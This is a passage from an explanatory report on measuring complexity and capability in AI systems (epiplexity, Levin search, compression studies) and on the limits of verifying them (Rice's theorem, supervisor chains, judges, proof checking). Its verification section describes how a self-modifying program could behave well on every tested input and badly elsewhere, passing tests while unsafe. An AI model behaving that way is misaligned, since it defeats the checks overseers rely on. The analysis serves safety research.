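Chess is similar. A short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. An observer with enough time to run it would need no knowledge of openings or tactics, and for that observer the best strategy would contain little information. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters because no real computer can finish the search.

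The amount of structure in an object depends on how much computation the observer can use. High epiplexity means that an observer with a particular limit on computation has much to learn from the data, but a more powerful observer may have less to learn from the same data.

### The case for epiplexity

Useless hash chains can raise logical depth and computational depth, and closed computation can hardly raise sophistication. Epiplexity is the first measure in this report that closed computation can raise but that neither real nor apparent noise inflates, at least in data from a random source. In one experiment, the cellular automaton rule 30 shows that apparent noise doesn't inflate epiplexity, and rule 54 shows that closed computation can raise it.

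Epiplexity also fits the intuition that self-play produces something new. By this measure, AlphaZero's training could create information that was unavailable to an observer with only the rules and limited computation.

Researchers can roughly estimate epiplexity from ordinary training runs, which nobody can do for sophistication. Because the definition includes the observer's computational limit, epiplexity could in principle give different scores for a system's designers and for the system itself. A claim that the system has outgrown its designers' understanding requires that difference.

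### Data, skill and designers

Epiplexity measures data relative to a learner, and a finished AI system isn't data. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) distinguishes the structure available to an observer, which epiplexity measures, from the structure a learning process acquires. A badly trained network may have learned little from data with high epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't imply skill at any particular task either. The measure counts all the structure in a model, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Even on a single task, the score can fall as the learner improves. In the second rule 54 experiment, the networks with the larger budget gave a shorter description of the data and had a lower epiplexity.

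A more basic doubt concerns the split between model and remainder. A short program could contain a learning algorithm but nothing learned, and train a network on the data while reading them. The definition permits this program because it assigns a probability to every possible dataset and needs only the time of one training run. If it gave the shortest total description, everything the network learned would count as entropy, and epiplexity would be tiny. In the large-budget formula, which uses the loss-curve estimate, this program ties with the stored network, apart from small overheads, because the estimate sets the stored network's length equal to the extra bits the program uses while its losses are still high. The definition settles ties in favour of the smaller program, which here is the one with nothing learned. The teacher-student code has usually been found to be several times shorter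 than the loss-curve estimate, which favours the stored network, but the only proven growth in epiplexity is logarithmic.

Nobody appears to have used epiplexity to measure a gap between designers and their system. The tools for an attempt exist, since Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version, S_T(X|d), for an observer who already has a string d. The choice of d would decide the result. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, points out that the score of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Designers have the code of their own training run, though it helps them only if they have time to run it. After training they also have the finished weights, w. If running the network fits within their budget, then

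S_T(behaviour|w) ≈ 0

because "run the network" predicts everything it does, apart from any random choices. Like time-bounded description length, the score collapses once training ends, whatever the designers understand.

### Epiplexity scores for the five objects

The five test objects are single files and programs, so the measure must be adapted to them. Applying the definition to one fixed file gives unstable results. If the file has no short, fast description, storing it in the model takes about as many bits as treating it as random, and a few bits of overhead determine whether the whole file counts as structure or as noise. Treating the file as one draw from the process that made it is safer. The other option is to use a system's behaviour as the data and have the learner predict each answer separately, as the networks in the experiments did.

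| Object | The file as one draw from its source | The system's behaviour as data |
|---|---|---|
| File of random weights | A small constant | Possibly large, because the same weights affect every answer |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Low for unrelated facts | Up to about the size of the table, if the same questions keep returning |
| Short program that tries every program | A few thousand bits at most | Unknown, but possibly large for a learner who can't afford the search |
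| End of the hash chain | A small constant if the chain starts from a random string; about 256 bits at most for the original | Not applicable |
| Self-play network | Unknown | Probably high for a learner with a modest budget, but unmeasured |

Under the first reading, noise gets a low score, as it should, but the self-play network can't be scored because nobody knows how much structure a learner could find in weight files from many separate training runs.

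The second reading suits the network better and suggests a way to get a number. Qiu and colleagues note that one can compress an existing model by training a student to imitate it and measuring the length of the student's code. For a self-play network, this number would describe the student rather than the original, and would depend on how closely the student had to match the original.

But noise and raw data can then count as structure again. A random weight that influences millions of answers is a regularity in those answers, just as the secret key is in the proof of logarithmic growth. A memorised telephone number is also worth storing if people ask for it often enough. On this reading, a long enough list of telephone numbers could score higher than a network that plays chess better than any person.

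## What makes a system capable: stored information, structure or speed

The main candidates for what makes a system capable are the information it contains, the structure it has learned and the time it saves. The answer determines whether a complexity measure should ever rank a long list of telephone numbers above a strong chess network.

Anton, who argued from Kolmogorov complexity (K) that a program can't improve itself, held that more capable programs contain more information. Legg's lower bound supports this for predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) emphasise structure instead. In *Learning is Forgetting*, they argue that a language model learns by keeping the information that helps with its task and discarding the rest, much as an MP3 file leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Finzi and colleagues also emphasise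 structure, though they don't claim that more of it means more skill at any particular task. The idea that capability is saved time goes back to Levin and to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, and starts from a program that knows nothing.

### Universal search

Levin's universal search, which he described in 1973, solves any problem whose answers a program can check, provided that some program can produce an answer. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* gives a version that takes only a few lines:

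1. Set a budget of T = 1 step.
2. Run every program of l bits for up to T × 2⁻ˡ steps, counting the time needed to check its output. Skip any program whose share is less than one step.
3. If an output passes the check, stop. Otherwise double T and start again.

Suppose some program of l bits produces a correct answer in t steps, including the check. It succeeds once the budget T reaches 2ˡ × t, and because T doubles each round, the budget of the successful round is below 2 × 2ˡ × t. If each program's code shows where it ends, the programs' shares of the budget add up to at most 1, so no round takes more steps than its budget. All the earlier rounds together take fewer steps than the last budget. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs.

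The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the solution program, not on the size of the problem. Universal search is therefore as fast as the best program for any checkable problem, up to a constant factor. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) notes that this constant is large enough to limit the method in practice. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* adds that the method works well only if checking is fast.

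According to *The program is still there*, an algorithm Marcus Hutter constructed in 2002 replaces the huge factor with 5. It takes at most five times the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, plus a constant for the time needed to find the proofs. *The New AI* warns that constants of either kind, multiplied or added, can make universal methods infeasible.

### What relevant knowledge is worth

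Suppose the shortest good solution program has 100 bits and runs for a million steps, on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Leaving out the factor of up to four, the search takes 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶ steps. Knowledge that shortens the program cuts this time exponentially:

| Bits of relevant knowledge | Bits left to find | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 billion years |
| 40 | 60 | 13 days |
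| 60 | 40 | About a second |
| 100 | 0 | A trillionth of a second |

So m bits of knowledge can shorten the search by a factor of up to 2ᵐ. For example, the solution might contain a routine that takes 45 bits to write. If a library gives that routine a 5-bit name, the program shrinks to 60 bits and the search falls from 40 billion years to 13 days.

A system that stored 40 bits of coin tosses would still have to find all 100 bits. Irrelevant knowledge can even slow the search. If every program has to begin with a bit that shows whether it uses the library, programs that don't use it are one bit longer and take twice as long to find.

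Researchers turned this into a simple learning method long before language models. *The New AI* describes a search that, each time it finds a program that solves the current problem, raises that program's probability for later problems and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives.

### Information as speed

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extend the argument to language models that reason in words before they answer. They assume that a program can check any proposed answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language or code that must pass a set of tests. In principle, a system can then succeed by trying every possible answer without learning anything, so learning only makes it faster.

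A model that reasons in words follows a path h of T(h) steps, which it takes with probability ν(h). Achille and Soatto define the cost of finding that path as

τ(h) = T(h) / ν(h)

Dividing run time by the probability of success keeps lucky guesses from counting as speed. Suppose a machine has to find a 40-bit password by trial. If it guesses the first 10 bits and tries all 2³⁰ ways to complete them, the run takes 1/1,024 as long as trying all 2⁴⁰ passwords. But only one guess in 1,024 is right, so τ is still 2⁴⁰.

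A path with probability ν(h) takes ℓ(h) = log₂ 1/ν(h) bits to encode, so τ(h) equals 2 to the power ℓ(h), times T(h). This is Levin's formula with the code length of a path in place of the length of a program. If training on data D shortens the code to ℓ(h|D), then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)

Ten bits of useful information in a prompt can therefore make a search about a thousand times faster. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the equation follows easily from the definition of τ. The more substantial result is that τ measures real search effort, because a deterministic search can find the path after visiting at most 2τ states.

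Achille and Soatto then derive an upper limit on the speed-up from data, using K in place of the model's code lengths. If a process q generates both the training data and the new tasks, the data provides information about the tasks only through q, so the speed-up is at most 2 to the power K(q). They conclude that learning saves the most time in a complex world, because a simple one would leave little to learn.

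Human text seems to come from a complex source. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical rule, the information shared by two consecutive stretches of text grows with their length n, roughly as n^β. Achille and Soatto put β at about 0.8 and suggest this growth could come from an endless supply of facts, a few of which come up constantly and most of which come up rarely. From this they derive that solutions of L tokens need training data in proportion to L^(1/(1−β)). With β = 0.8 the exponent is 5, but they use 1.25, so their estimate that 10,000-token solutions need about 100,000 training tokens doesn't follow from their formula.

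K also doesn't capture what a system gains from self-play. In a closed run, AlphaZero's code, rules and seed already determine its games, so the games add almost no information about good moves as measured by K. Yet training on them greatly reduces the search needed to find a good move. The equation with ℓ allows for this because ℓ is the code length under a real model, which can't simulate millions of games internally. Measuring the speed a closed system gains therefore requires a description length with a time limit.

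### Success without learning

If information is valuable because it saves time, a system with more time needs less of it. Suppose a task takes 2⁶⁰ steps without any knowledge. A system limited to 2⁴⁰ steps has to learn 20 relevant bits to solve it, one with 2⁵⁰ steps needs 10, and one with 2⁶⁰ needs none. Achille and Soatto call systems that succeed by brute force "savants" and warn that better benchmark scores may come with less insight. They recommend measuring success per unit of time and penalizing slow answers during training.

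The drop in epiplexity once Finzi and colleagues' networks could afford to simulate rule 54 step by step is a similar effect.

Achille and Soatto state that their theory covers only tasks with a known way to check an answer. Nobody can work out a stranger's telephone number by searching through possible numbers, because nothing in a number shows that it is the right one. A system has to store such facts or get them from outside.

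### How closely compression follows benchmark scores

A language model's loss on a text is also the length of a code for that text, so better prediction means better compression. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also perform better. They compared 31 public models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics with the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. The average score fell almost linearly as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.93.

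The correlation between compression and test scores depended on using text that matched the skill being tested. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages. They also left three models out of the mathematics results because those models had apparently been trained on some of the benchmark questions.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) repeated the comparison with 80 base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions. It used 7,000 samples of text published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Models that compressed scientific papers and code into fewer bits tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. The rank correlation between compressed size and MMLU score was −0.884.

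Model size may explain much of this correlation. In the same data, a curve based only on the number of parameters accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression. The curve falls from about 8.5% of the text's original size at one billion parameters to about 6.5% at 30 billion. If larger models also do better on MMLU, the two scores will correlate even if they are otherwise barely related.

Compression is not a single ability either. Tan and colleagues found that models that compressed code better than their overall score predicted usually did the same with scientific papers, but their advantage on code had almost no relation to how well they compressed news.

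These studies measure the length of the encoded text but not the length of the model. In epiplexity's terms, they measure the remainder rather than the structure. Good compression of new text is evidence that a model has learned regularities that hold beyond its training data, but it doesn't show how many bits those regularities take up.

### Correlations that hold within one family

Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, measured compression inside the model instead, by how compactly it arranges its internal representations of words. They compared this with overall ability in 18 open models:

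| Models compared | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| OPT family | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 family | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 family | 0.83 |
| All 18 models | 0.45 |

Across all 18 models, the measure's correlation with size was 0.94. Within a family, larger models are usually more capable, so a measure that tracks only size also appears to track ability. Zang and colleagues blame noise for the failure across families. Directions in which the representations hardly vary contain mostly noise, but the formula counts them as strong compression. A correction that reduces their influence raised the correlation across all 18 models to 0.97.

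For text compression, the training data seem to matter more than the model family. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their architectures and sizes differ. It bases this on *LLMs on the Line* (2025), in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that data determine how one loss relates to another. Two models with equal losses but different data may therefore have different capabilities.

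Pretraining loss can also fail to predict how capable a model will be after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In three of five groups, some models with a lower pretraining loss ended up worse at reasoning than models with a higher one.

Conklin and colleagues looked for a measure that works across model families. For 47 open models from six families, they estimated how much information the internal representations keep about the current text and about the text that follows. The amount kept about the following text had almost no correlation with average benchmark performance (0.08), but the ratio of the two amounts had a moderate correlation (0.52). Models that did better therefore tended to keep proportionally less information that was useless for prediction, which suggests that learned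 structure matters more than total information. However, a better predictor was how much information the representations contained about which answers people prefer (0.76), so the content of the structure also matters.

### Skills shrink, facts don't

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Han, Liu and Sun (2024) tracked how many parameters a model needs for a given level of performance. For each model, they divided the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance by the number it actually has. For the best open models since 2023, this ratio doubled about every 3.3 months on five benchmarks. At that rate, a model can match last year's best with about a twelfth of the parameters. They caution that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model.

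A network's parameters set an upper limit on its K, and networks with a much lower limit can now reach the same measured skill. This counts against the idea that a more capable system must contain more information.

Factual knowledge behaves differently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, such as when a little-known institution was founded, graded into seven levels of obscurity. If the founding year could be any of about 500, specifying it takes about nine bits, however much the model reasons. Earlier studies that Li cites found that language models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

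Li found that size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In a group of 100 models with known release dates, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had become as compressible as skills, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

Li also examined mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters predicted factual accuracy better than the number used per token, so for facts, storage matters more than the computation behind each answer.

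Li's choice of questions somewhat inflates the link with size. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This favours questions that larger models answer better, but it doesn't obviously explain why newer models show so little improvement.

### What goes when a model loses bits

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning sets many weights to zero. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. If a model kept all its skills after this, most of the bits in the original file would have been irrelevant to those skills.

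In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models and tested each on 16 tasks to see what models lose first. They used four random kinds of damage and three standard methods of pruning or quantisation. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under every kind of damage. The order was also similar across models under pruning (correlation above 0.9), but not under quantisation (about 0.1).

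Among the capital cities that the undamaged models knew, damaged models were most likely to forget those that seldom appeared with their country in a large collection of training text. They kept the capitals of well-known countries longer than almost anything else, while their arithmetic became more fragile with each number added to a sum. Damaged models therefore lose whichever facts and skills were least secure, rather than simply losing facts and keeping skills.

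The evidence on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is less clear. Wang and Bagci didn't test it, but they cite an evaluation of pruning, quantisation and distillation which found that the models kept their knowledge but reasoned worse. They note that earlier studies are hard to compare because they varied the damage, the tasks and the scoring at once.

In compressed models, too, better prediction does not always mean greater skill. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that the correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 on one benchmark to 0.20 on another. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it ranks the right option first, so its predictions can get worse without changing the answer, or improve on average while a wrong option moves into first place. In tests on financial tasks, *Damage Predicts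 Recovery* (2026) found that one quantised model predicted ordinary text better than another but was worse at answering numerical questions.

### More time for each answer

A model can solve more problems if it uses more computation when answering, even though its weights, and therefore its K, stay the same.

How much extra time helps depends on how the system spends it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem within 1,000 steps and a 12% chance within 10,000. If it restarts after every 1,000 steps, it needs 10,000 steps on average. If it restarts after every 10,000, it needs about 83,000. Achille and Soatto show that a fixed schedule of short and long attempts takes at most a logarithmic factor longer than restarting at the best cutoff, even when nobody knows that cutoff in advance.

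Silver and colleagues varied AlphaZero's thinking time and found that it gained more playing strength from extra time than Stockfish did. The Navier–Stokes proof by OpenAI's agents is a more extreme case, but one success doesn't show how capability grows with computation.

Achille and Soatto propose that their theory explains a power law that other researchers observed between training and answering time in reasoning models. The explanation assumes that Hilberg's law holds for the data and that the model learns nearly as well as possible, so the trend supports the theory only indirectly.

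### Which measures fit

K fits factual recall best, because a system can't derive an arbitrary fact and has to use bits to store it. K fits skill poorly, since newer models do the same tasks with far fewer parameters, and extra thinking time improves results without changing the weights.

Measures of structure fit the results on text compression and internal representations only loosely. Nobody has estimated epiplexity for the 80 models that Tan and colleagues compared. The closest experiments, including the chess transfer tests, concern the training data rather than the finished system.

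For problems with a quick check, saved time is the closest match to capability. Levin complexity, Kt(y), is roughly the logarithm of the time that universal search needs to find an answer y, so the number of times that a system halves this search is about

Kt(y) − Kt(y | system)

Unlike logical depth, this difference ignores the time that went into making the system unless it saves time later. For the five test objects, it gives these results:

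| Object | Search time saved |
|---|---|
| File of random weights | None on ordinary problems |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Nearly all of it for questions on the list, usually none for others |
| Short program that tries every program | Almost none, since it is the search used for comparison |
| End of the hash chain | None, unless the problem asks for that string |
| Self-play network | Probably a great deal in its own game, little or none elsewhere |

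The result depends on the choice of problems. A table of chess endgames would beat the network on the positions it lists but lose on almost all others. A single capability score would need an agreed list of problems and a decision about how much each one counts, neither of which can be derived from the system's code or weights.

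## What makes a system hard to verify

A high Kolmogorov complexity (K) doesn't prevent proofs about a program, except when they concern extreme abilities, such as Legg's example of predicting every sequence up to a given complexity. A low K doesn't make proofs easy either, since some of the programs that have resisted analysis longest are among the shortest anyone has studied.

### Ten rules that took decades

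A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer program. It moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Its current state and the symbol in the current cell determine which rule it follows. The rule either halts the machine or specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine with five states has ten rules, and each rule can take 21 forms. There are therefore 21¹⁰ (about 16.7 trillion) five-state machines, so 44 bits are enough to specify any of them.

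In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that starts on a tape of 0s and halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the longest run. An online group, most of them software engineers and students, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

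Removing redundant cases left 181,385,789 machines to check. Running a machine is enough to show that it halts, if it does. The usual way to show that a machine never halts was to look for a closed set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one. A configuration is the tape's contents plus the machine's position and state, and a set is closed if one step from any member leads to another member. A machine that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it never halts.

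One technique of this kind, adapted from Georgi Georgiev's 2003 program Skelet, settled more than 99.87% of the machines that don't simply loop. Skelet had left 43 machines undecided, and 13 machines needed individual proofs in the final proof. Skelet #1 starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take a computer running at a billion billion steps a second about 170 trillion trillion years. Skelet #17 took almost 7,000 lines of proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the whole proof into Lean in July 2026, at first leaving out only these two machines. The translations for both followed within two weeks.

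Each of these machines fits in 44 bits, so K can't explain why general methods settled nearly all of them while a few took decades. Endless running time doesn't explain it either, since a machine that only ever moves right obviously runs forever too. Researchers are now working on the six-state machines, and AI solvers helped them settle noticeably more of these in September 2026, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*. But Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines pose hard mathematical problems.

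### Half a kilobyte that set theory can't settle

The standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle how some larger machines behave. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. They also mentioned a simpler design, which derives every theorem of set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction, but thought it would need a huge number of states.

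Later programmers made the simpler plan work with far fewer states. By August 2025 the record was 432 states, and four new records followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, most with help from AI systems. The smallest machine now known has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it, and Claude helped write a computer-checked proof that it works.

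The machine searches through all proofs in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and halts if one of them ends in "0 = 1". If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZF can't prove that the machine runs forever. If ZF is also sound, it can't prove that the machine halts. The machine's rule table takes about 4,200 bits to write out.

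Even smaller machines may have this property. The five-state proof uses only methods that would also work in ZF, so the smallest such machine has at least six states. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson suggests it might have seven, eight or nine.

The difficulty of verifying a machine depends on the axioms and the question as well as the machine. A stronger theory that proves ZF consistent also proves that the 215-state machine never halts. Anyone can find out whether it halts within its first million steps by running it.

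### Rice's theorem

These machines are examples of a general limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property that depends only on what a program does, provided that some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. For safety, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Suppose also that a program that never answers counts as safe, and let q be an unsafe program.
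2. Take any program M and any input w. Write a new program that first runs M on w and, if M ever halts, behaves like q from then on.
3. The new program is unsafe if M halts on w. Otherwise it never answers, so it is safe.
4. The checker's verdict would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every M and w, so no such checker exists.

(If a program that never answers counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe q.)

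Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to self-modification, represented by a rule that turns each program into its successor. The extended theorem assumes that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, that a program that never produces an output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

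Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor, but the paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and each successor keeps only the answer to the input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is right about the successor of every program known to be safe. The theorem holds here only because nobody can tell in general which programs were safe to begin with.

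The conclusion also holds for some other rules. Suppose that each successor, given any input, searches for the first number for which its predecessor outputs 0. If the predecessor produces an output for every input, the successor does so only if such a number exists, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether one exists. But the theorem's first assumption seldom fits real systems, because they rewrite their code, and two programs that behave identically may rewrite themselves into programs that behave differently.

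### Supervisors and tests

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a chain of supervisors, in which a second AI system checks the first and a third checks the second. The paper argues that a supervisor able to audit all the behaviour of a general AI must itself be a general AI. If that supervisor also modifies itself, the same theorem applies to it, and nothing supervises the last system in the chain. According to the paper, this defeats several proposals for overseeing advanced AI, including debates between AI systems.

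The argument assumes that a supervisor works out for itself whether the other system is safe. A supervisor that only checks proofs needs much less ability. The kernel of Lean, the part that checks each step of a proof, is a fixed program that can check proofs it could never have found.

The paper's more useful result is that a program can behave well on every input the testers try and badly on all the others. If the testers add inputs for each new version, the next version can behave well on those too. A system can therefore get perfect scores at every stage without ever being safe. This is a weakness of any safety case that rests on tests alone.

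Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to extend the result to every verifier that finishes in a finite time. The argument is that such a verifier can look at only finitely many inputs, but one that reads the program's code can draw conclusions about inputs it never tries. In the busy beaver proof, for example, each closed set covers infinitely many steps, and a computer can check many of these sets quickly.

### One program built with its proof

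Rice's theorem covers all programs at once, but designers need to verify only their own, which they can build to make a proof possible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. But a laptop's ability to run every program that fits in its memory, including incomprehensible ones, doesn't make its calculator app hard to verify.

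Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, and propose starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property.

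Every system must also halt. An ordinary neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations for each input. If its input has L bits, one can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a second program, the judge, approve or reject each output. This makes the question decidable, but the search would take far too long. A prompt of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values.

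Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge on each output as it appears and to replace anything it rejects with a harmless answer. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, without anyone having to analyse the network. An agent, however, feeds its own outputs back into the network in a loop, and if the loop never ends, the judge may never receive a final output. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the total number of steps to something of the order of 2⁸⁰, which a computer running at a billion billion steps a second would reach in two weeks.

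Safety can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. For example, a program that checks whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes always halts, but the claim that it never returns "no" is Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven. The exhaustive check works only because the inputs also have a limited length.

In a direct reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can verify one fixed, finite system. But a self-modifying system may take many finite forms, and a guarantee would have to cover all of them. By a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no program can even list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Some questions about a single finite system are also PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Many of those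 problems seem to need enormous amounts of time.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns all statements at once. Many particular statements about every finite structure have short proofs. For example, a proof that a filter deletes a forbidden command holds on a computer of any size. If every permitted modification leaves the filter in place, the proof also covers all later versions.

When a modification does invalidate the old proof, the system can wait until someone checks a new one. Gumbau Mezquita lists this as a practical option, called proof-carrying code, and notes that the system loses time at every change and can't make safe changes whose proofs are too long to check. Designers might accept these drawbacks, which don't prove that verification is impossible.

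### Why checking can be cheap

The expense of PSPACE-hard problems lies in finding the answer. Checking an answer that comes with the right evidence can take far less work.

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test a claim that a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random column r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is wrong, the two answers differ at least half the time.

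For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion multiplications of single numbers, while one round of the test takes 300 million. Twenty rounds take six billion, and a wrong C has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power asks random questions of a much more powerful but untrusted prover. A prover defending a false claim has to give consistent answers to questions it can't foresee. Building on work by several others, Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that an efficient verifier can check the answer to any PSPACE problem this way. The verifier can make the chance of accepting a false answer as small as one in 2¹⁰⁰. PSPACE-hardness is therefore much less of an obstacle to a verifier that can tolerate that chance of error and has a powerful enough prover, though the prover may need an infeasible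 amount of time.

Succinct proofs compress such an exchange into one short message that anyone can check, although they usually rely on cryptographic assumptions. The proofs of compliance that Hasan recommends could take this form. A company could also use one to show that a particular network produced a particular output, without anyone having to repeat the computation. The proof would not show that the output was harmless unless a program could test for harm.

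Fast proof checking helps only when the proof is short enough to write down. In a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, no computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every proof up to that length, and no program can do this. Some short, provable statements about short programs therefore have proofs too long for anyone to write down.

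### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs too long for any person to follow in full. One was a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had originally proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean.

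The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups is 43 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than 16 months. But Lean's kernel checked every logical step, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The work also exposed a problem in a published argument for one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The Lean proof takes another route there, one of its 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The Lean proof was therefore better for verification than the 15,000 pages of the published proof, although it is far longer and no easier to understand.

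Discovery can be cheap as well. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding solutions to a set of open problems cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. The model that found the arguments then formalized them in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that to learn what these files prove, a person has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

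People can verify a result well before they understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents new results on the Kakeya conjecture and two other subjects. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

One of these results refutes the exponential time hypothesis, which held, roughly, that every algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in the original paper to calculate when its new algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. The best version does so only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. The original paper doesn't give this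 number, so a reader could be certain that the theorem is true and still not know that the algorithm is useless in practice.

### What the statement leaves out

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's ten results, for which a mathematician still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem.

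A Lean statement can differ from the printed theorem, as work on the exponential time hypothesis shows. Szeider found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the printed theorem, though one that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's models also refuted it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared that Lean proof with the printed one.

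These were favourable cases, because mathematicians already agreed on definitions of algorithms, formulas and running time. "Safe" has no agreed formal definition. A programmer can express "never sends this command" in a line of code, but "never helps anyone to cause serious harm" would need a definition of harm and a model of how the system's words affect people, and either could be wrong. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty in their proposal, and a system that always satisfies a badly chosen judge can still do damage.

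People can therefore verify a system they don't understand, however complex it is, provided they can write down what they want to know. They need to do this even when the system is simple.

### The price of an answer

Designers who hold a network's weights have a complete description of it, but they lack answers to particular questions about it. The amount of computation needed to answer a question varies enormously. Designers can find out what the network does with one input by running it once, but finding out whether any input produces a particular behavior may take more runs than anyone could perform.

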